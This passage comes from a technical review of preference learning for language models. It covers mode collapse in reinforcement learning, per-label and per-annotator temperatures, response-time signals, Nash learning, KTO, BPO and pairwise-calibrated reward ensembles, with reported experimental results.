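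*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. For example, suppose a model starts by writing 1 in 30% of cases, 2 in 10% and something invalid in 60%, and training adjusts a separate score for each output by small steps up the gradient of the average reward. Each step raises a valid output's score in proportion to how often the model already writes it. By the time 99% of the output is valid, the odds of 1 over 2 have gone from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, although both numbers always earned the same reward. A KL penalty would eventually pull the odds back to 3 to 1, but the pull is weak when β is small.

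Mode collapse may also occur because a model cannot represent the varied policy it should learn. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when every valid answer earns one point, lowering the temperature β brings the ideal policy closer to the base model with its invalid answers removed. A lower temperature should therefore preserve the variety among valid answers. But a model that cannot represent this policy may get more reward by memorising one valid answer.

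Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first and last digits match. The policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it cannot directly match the last digit to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the ideal policy would produce about half the time. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

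As Dymetman stresses, the same limited model could have kept more variety, but then fewer of its sequences would have been valid. The version that best covered all the valid sequences produced a valid one only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. A model this limited therefore has to lose some variety to produce valid sequences more reliably.

Dymetman also tried a policy that conditioned on both earlier digits, so it could represent the ideal solution. It still collapsed at low β when training started from the base model, but it collapsed much less when training started from a solution already trained at a moderate β. The rewards, final β and model capacity were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the path that training took.

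The cause of mode collapse is harder to identify in finished chatbots. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should be equally likely, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 in log-odds. It would take a sampling temperature of about 6 to reduce that lead to 10 to 1. If the reference policy had been indifferent between the options, preference training would need 80% of labels to favour one option to produce that lead at β = 0.1, but only 53.5% at β = 0.01. The paper traces the collapse to post-training for instruction following, which can include imitation of example answers as well as preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation alone left some models too repetitive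 and others too varied.

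## Which repairs work?

An engineer who doubts the softmax rule can let its temperature vary, replace the rule with a more flexible one, or drop the assumption that one set of scores describes everyone. Each approach has improved results in at least one test, but many of the tests used simulated choices.

### A temperature for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own inverse temperature, 1/τ, which they call β:

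β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. In the larger of two experiments, the threshold θ was set to 0.4 and the steepness k to 30, so a label with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.5 got 0.05. In practice the formula comes close to either keeping a label or discarding it.

The experiments used two sets of questions, one of 205 and one of about 30,000, written to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. Each question had a correct or least biased answer and an answer that the bias favours. The researchers simulated labels rather than collecting them from people, and the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model, Mistral 7B, against it. The table shows how often Mistral 7B gave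 the unbiased answer.

| Training | 205 questions | 30,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 42.4% |
| Fixed β of 1 | 10% | 1.8% |
| β set for each label | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The small set had only 21 test questions, so the gain over the untrained model there could be due to chance. The gain is clear on the large set, and the model did about as well as before on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of truthfulness. The method also helped when the simulated labels favoured the biased answer by 5 to 1, though it helped less (53.5%).

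Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than β = 1. This follows from the softmax rule, because at any fixed β the best-fitting scores for a 3 to 1 majority rank the majority's answer higher. Setting β separately for each label can reverse this ranking. If β is 0.05 for labels that chose the biased answer and 0.95 for the others, the best-fitting scores put the unbiased answer about 2.5 points ahead.

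But the formula is then no longer a model of choice, because its probabilities don't add up to 100%. With those scores, it gives the unbiased answer a 91% chance of being picked and the biased one 47%. A true temperature would be the same whichever answer the person picked. Horter and colleagues tried something close to that on the small set by making β depend on the question instead of the chosen answer. The model then gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β.

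All the benefit therefore comes from the judge's opinion about which answer is biased. On the small set, the judge (ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking) rated the biased answer as more biased in 98% of pairs. On the large set, a Mistral 7B judge did so in 82% of pairs, after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types for which it tended to rate the unbiased answer as more biased. The method's gain over the fixed β was more than 80 points for the 21 biases that this judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

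A judge this accurate could label the pairs itself, and the experiments don't show what the simulated human labels added. Real annotators would be a harder test, because a judge trained on human writing may share their mistakes.

### A temperature for each kind of feedback or each person

Steering a robot with awkward controls is harder than choosing between two recordings of it, so demonstrations may be noisier than comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) fitted a separate temperature to each kind of feedback. The researchers fixed the scale of the scores by first telling people which rewards to pursue.

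Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, in a grid world where the controls sometimes slipped. The researchers tried to infer each reward using temperatures fitted on the other four. Fitted temperatures gave better inferences from demonstrations than a default of 1. Fitting made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request.

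In simulations, overestimating people's consistency did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an algorithm considers only two possibilities, that A is one point better than B or that B is one point better than A, and a person picks the worse answer by mistake. If the algorithm assumes a temperature of 1, it assigns 73% probability to the wrong possibility. If it assumes 0.2, meaning more consistent choices, it assigns 99.3%. This matters when the range of possible rewards is fixed, as it was in the simulations. In DPO, misjudging consistency by the same factor in every comparison only rescales the scores.

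Fitting a temperature also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were over-optimistic. In the short-sighted case, an algorithm given information about the bias did much better.

Other methods fit one temperature per annotator. In the earlier example where half the labellers toss coins, these methods would give the coin-tossers a very high temperature and recover the readers' true scores, provided each person labelled enough pairs. But they assume that everyone shares those scores. If a minority consistently prefers the opposite answers, the best-fitting temperature for them is infinite, and the model treats their firm preferences as coin tosses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also notes that each person's temperature stays fixed across contexts. A single temperature can't describe an annotator who judges code expertly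 but guesses about poetry.

### Response times

Because people decide faster when they feel more strongly, response times could measure the strength of a preference without any extra questions. In the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, suppose the drift u equals the score gap, the noise has variance 1 per unit of time and the thresholds are at +a and −a. If +1 and −1 stand for the two choices, then

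average choice / average decision time = u/a

When a = 1, the person picks the worse option once in 400 choices at a gap of 3, and once in 22,000 at a gap of 5. An algorithm given only the choices can hardly tell these gaps apart. The average decision times, 0.33 and 0.20, differ enough that timing a few dozen choices would distinguish them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* to find a person's favourite option with fewer errors. Response times helped most when preferences were strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the idea to neural reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They prove that the estimation error for a linear reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added.

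Neither set of experiments shows that the method works on people. Li and colleagues fitted the model to participants in three real datasets, but then simulated new choices and response times from the fitted model. Sawarni and colleagues simulated choices and response times for pairs of AI-generated images. In each case, the simulated response times followed the model the algorithm assumed.

Response times could also recover an average preference that choices alone cannot. In the Pell Grant example, most votes go against mentioning the grant, although mentioning it is better on average. In the model, at a labeller temperature of 1, users who want the information decide nearly five times as fast as the others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each response time so that the weighted votes average to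 the mean preference. The method works with anonymous labellers who give one label each.

They tested it on real choices and response times from 98 people deciding between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The Bradley-Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so the improvement was small.

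The method assumes that all labellers need the same amount of evidence before deciding. If some decide on less, the method will treat their quick votes as strong preferences and give them too much weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to new people, also assumes a fixed evidence threshold.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by comparing response times only within a group, such as one annotator's labels. It ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger score gaps. When each group has only one comparison, its loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. On simulated data, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

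It performed poorly with real response times from the MultiPref dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, rating the strength of each preference and justifying it, obscured the signal. Reading time is another likely problem, because a pair of long responses takes longer to judge however strong the preference is.

The method did work when the researchers ranked pairs by how much each pair's four annotators agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley-Terry model, while ranking pairs by how strongly annotators said they preferred an answer raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain from agreement may not require a new choice model, though, because training the Bradley-Terry model on the share of votes for each answer would give it much the same information.

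### Rules that allow cycles

A general preference model takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring either one separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a version for language models that includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. The model represents each answer as a unit vector and computes a score for the pair that changes sign when the answers are swapped (*General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

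In two dimensions, each vector is a direction on a circle, and the pair's score is the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle. Each scores 0.87 against the next, so it wins 70% of the time if the logistic curve converts scores to probabilities.

A model with one score per answer can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so general preference models easily outperform it on data built to contain cycles. On more ordinary tests the advantage is small. For example, Huang and colleagues gained 1.7 and 0.9 points on RewardBench 2 by adding a cyclic term to the Bradley-Terry model.

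If preferences can form cycles, there may be no best answer to train toward. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded when people prefer its answer to the other's. At the equilibrium, no rival policy would win more than half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. For the three answers on the circle, the equilibrium policy writes each a third of the time.

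Nash learning needs no scores, but it still favors the majority. If 70% of people prefer A to B and these are the only answers, the equilibrium policy always gives A, unless a penalty keeps it near the reference policy. In the Pell Grant example, it would leave out the grant. Its worst-case guarantee still allows large losses, but it is the best available from choices alone, according to Echenique and colleagues, who credit the result to Gölz and colleagues' work on distortion.

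Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more than equal gains. KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad. It measures how far the answer's implicit reward lies from a reference point and passes the difference through a logistic curve, with separate weights for good and bad answers.

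Because the curve flattens at both ends, labels that strongly conflict with the model's current estimates have little effect on KTO training. The curve's slope is 0.25 at the reference point but 0.007 at five points on the wrong side of it. DPO, by contrast, gives 99% of the maximum weight to a pair that is wrong by five points. Mislabelled answers should therefore affect KTO less than DPO, whether or not labellers follow prospect theory. Echenique and colleagues note that KTO still assumes a single reward.

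### Better fit or easier training?

A new loss function can outperform DPO without describing human choices any better. In *BPO*, for example, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so the labels did not depend on human choices.

DPO depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, r_w − r_l, so the preferred solution can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. BPO replaces the gap with the smaller of r_w and −αr_l, where α is a setting between 0 and 1, so training has to improve whichever is lagging. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 18.8% for DPO, and 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 41.0%. (The paper advertises a gain of 11.7 points over DPO for the Qwen model, but measures it from the model's 35.0%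 before training.)

The researchers also kept DPO's gap but replaced the logistic curve with four alternatives. These scored between 41.7% and 43.5% on the Qwen model, although there were no human errors for them to fit. Gains of one or two points from a new choice rule are therefore weak evidence that the rule is true.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two explanations. They ranked pairs of comparisons at random, so the rankings contained no information about preference strength. The reward model still predicted MultiPref's held-out labels better than the main Bradley-Terry baseline, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. The random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0 points gained there with the real rankings seem to come from information in the annotators' agreement. Researchers who propose new choice rules seldom have such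 a clean control. A more direct test of fit would check whether a rule predicts the *share* of people who pick each answer in new pairs.

### Several reward functions

Soft Preference Learning and preference matching try to preserve disagreement within one policy. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues instead train several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that favour one answer equals the share of people who favour it.

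In the snack experiment, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% M&M's over Fruit Snacks and 61% KitKat over Fruit Snacks, which no Bradley-Terry model can fit. Four reward functions with these rankings and weights fit all three rates exactly:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 42% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 19% |
| M&M's, Fruit Snacks, KitKat | 16% |

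Other sets fit equally well. If the first weight rises to 58%, the third falls to 3%, and the last ranking becomes Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat, all three rates stay the same. M&M's are the favourite of 16% of people in the original set but of nobody in the new one. Votes on pairs can't determine which set is right, so a calibrated set may not match the actual groups in the population.

The number of reward functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of people. If each reward function copies a randomly chosen person, the average squared error with k of them is at most 1/(4k), so 25 are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate set by training one reward model on the vote shares, training each later model on the errors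 that remain, and readjusting the weights after each addition.

They tested this on four datasets, three with human labels and one with labels derived from reward models' scores. On new prompts, two to four reward models generally matched the vote shares better than any single reward function that always picks the same answer in a pair. This is a weak baseline, because if the vote is 70 to 30, such a function must be wrong by at least 30 points, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% exactly. The stronger argument for several reward functions is that, later in training, a single policy trained with a small β would turn the 70% into near-certainty. An engineer could instead train one policy per reward function and let users choose between them, or show several answers together.

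Instead of training those policies, the researchers had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings often differed considerably. Some of that variation may be error, since each model is a weak predictor by itself.

Pairwise calibration also treats every split vote as a difference in taste. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, a calibrated set gives a fifth of its weight to reward functions that prefer B. A policy trained on one of those functions would consistently give the worse answer.

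### What the repairs require

| Repair | Needs, besides ordinary labels | Still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature for each label | A trusted judge and some known answers | The judge recognises the bias |
| Temperature for each kind of feedback | Tasks with known rewards | People are equally noisy on new tasks |
| Temperature for each annotator | Annotator identities and many labels from each | Everyone shares the same scores |
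| Response times | Timing data, and identities if people differ in speed | Time reflects strength of preference |
| Nash learning | Nothing extra | The majority's preference is the right target |
| KTO | Good-or-bad verdicts instead of pairs | One reward suits everyone |
| Pairwise calibration | Several people's labels for each pair | Split votes reflect differences in taste |

Repeated labels have the best support so far for chatbot answers, because agreement between annotators improved a reward model where real response times did not. They are also expensive, since four labels per pair cost as much as single labels on four times as many pairs. Ranking by agreement let Kaufmann and colleagues match the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2 with only about 30% fewer pairs. Telling mistakes from differences in taste would also require tracking who gave each label and asking some of the same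 people again.
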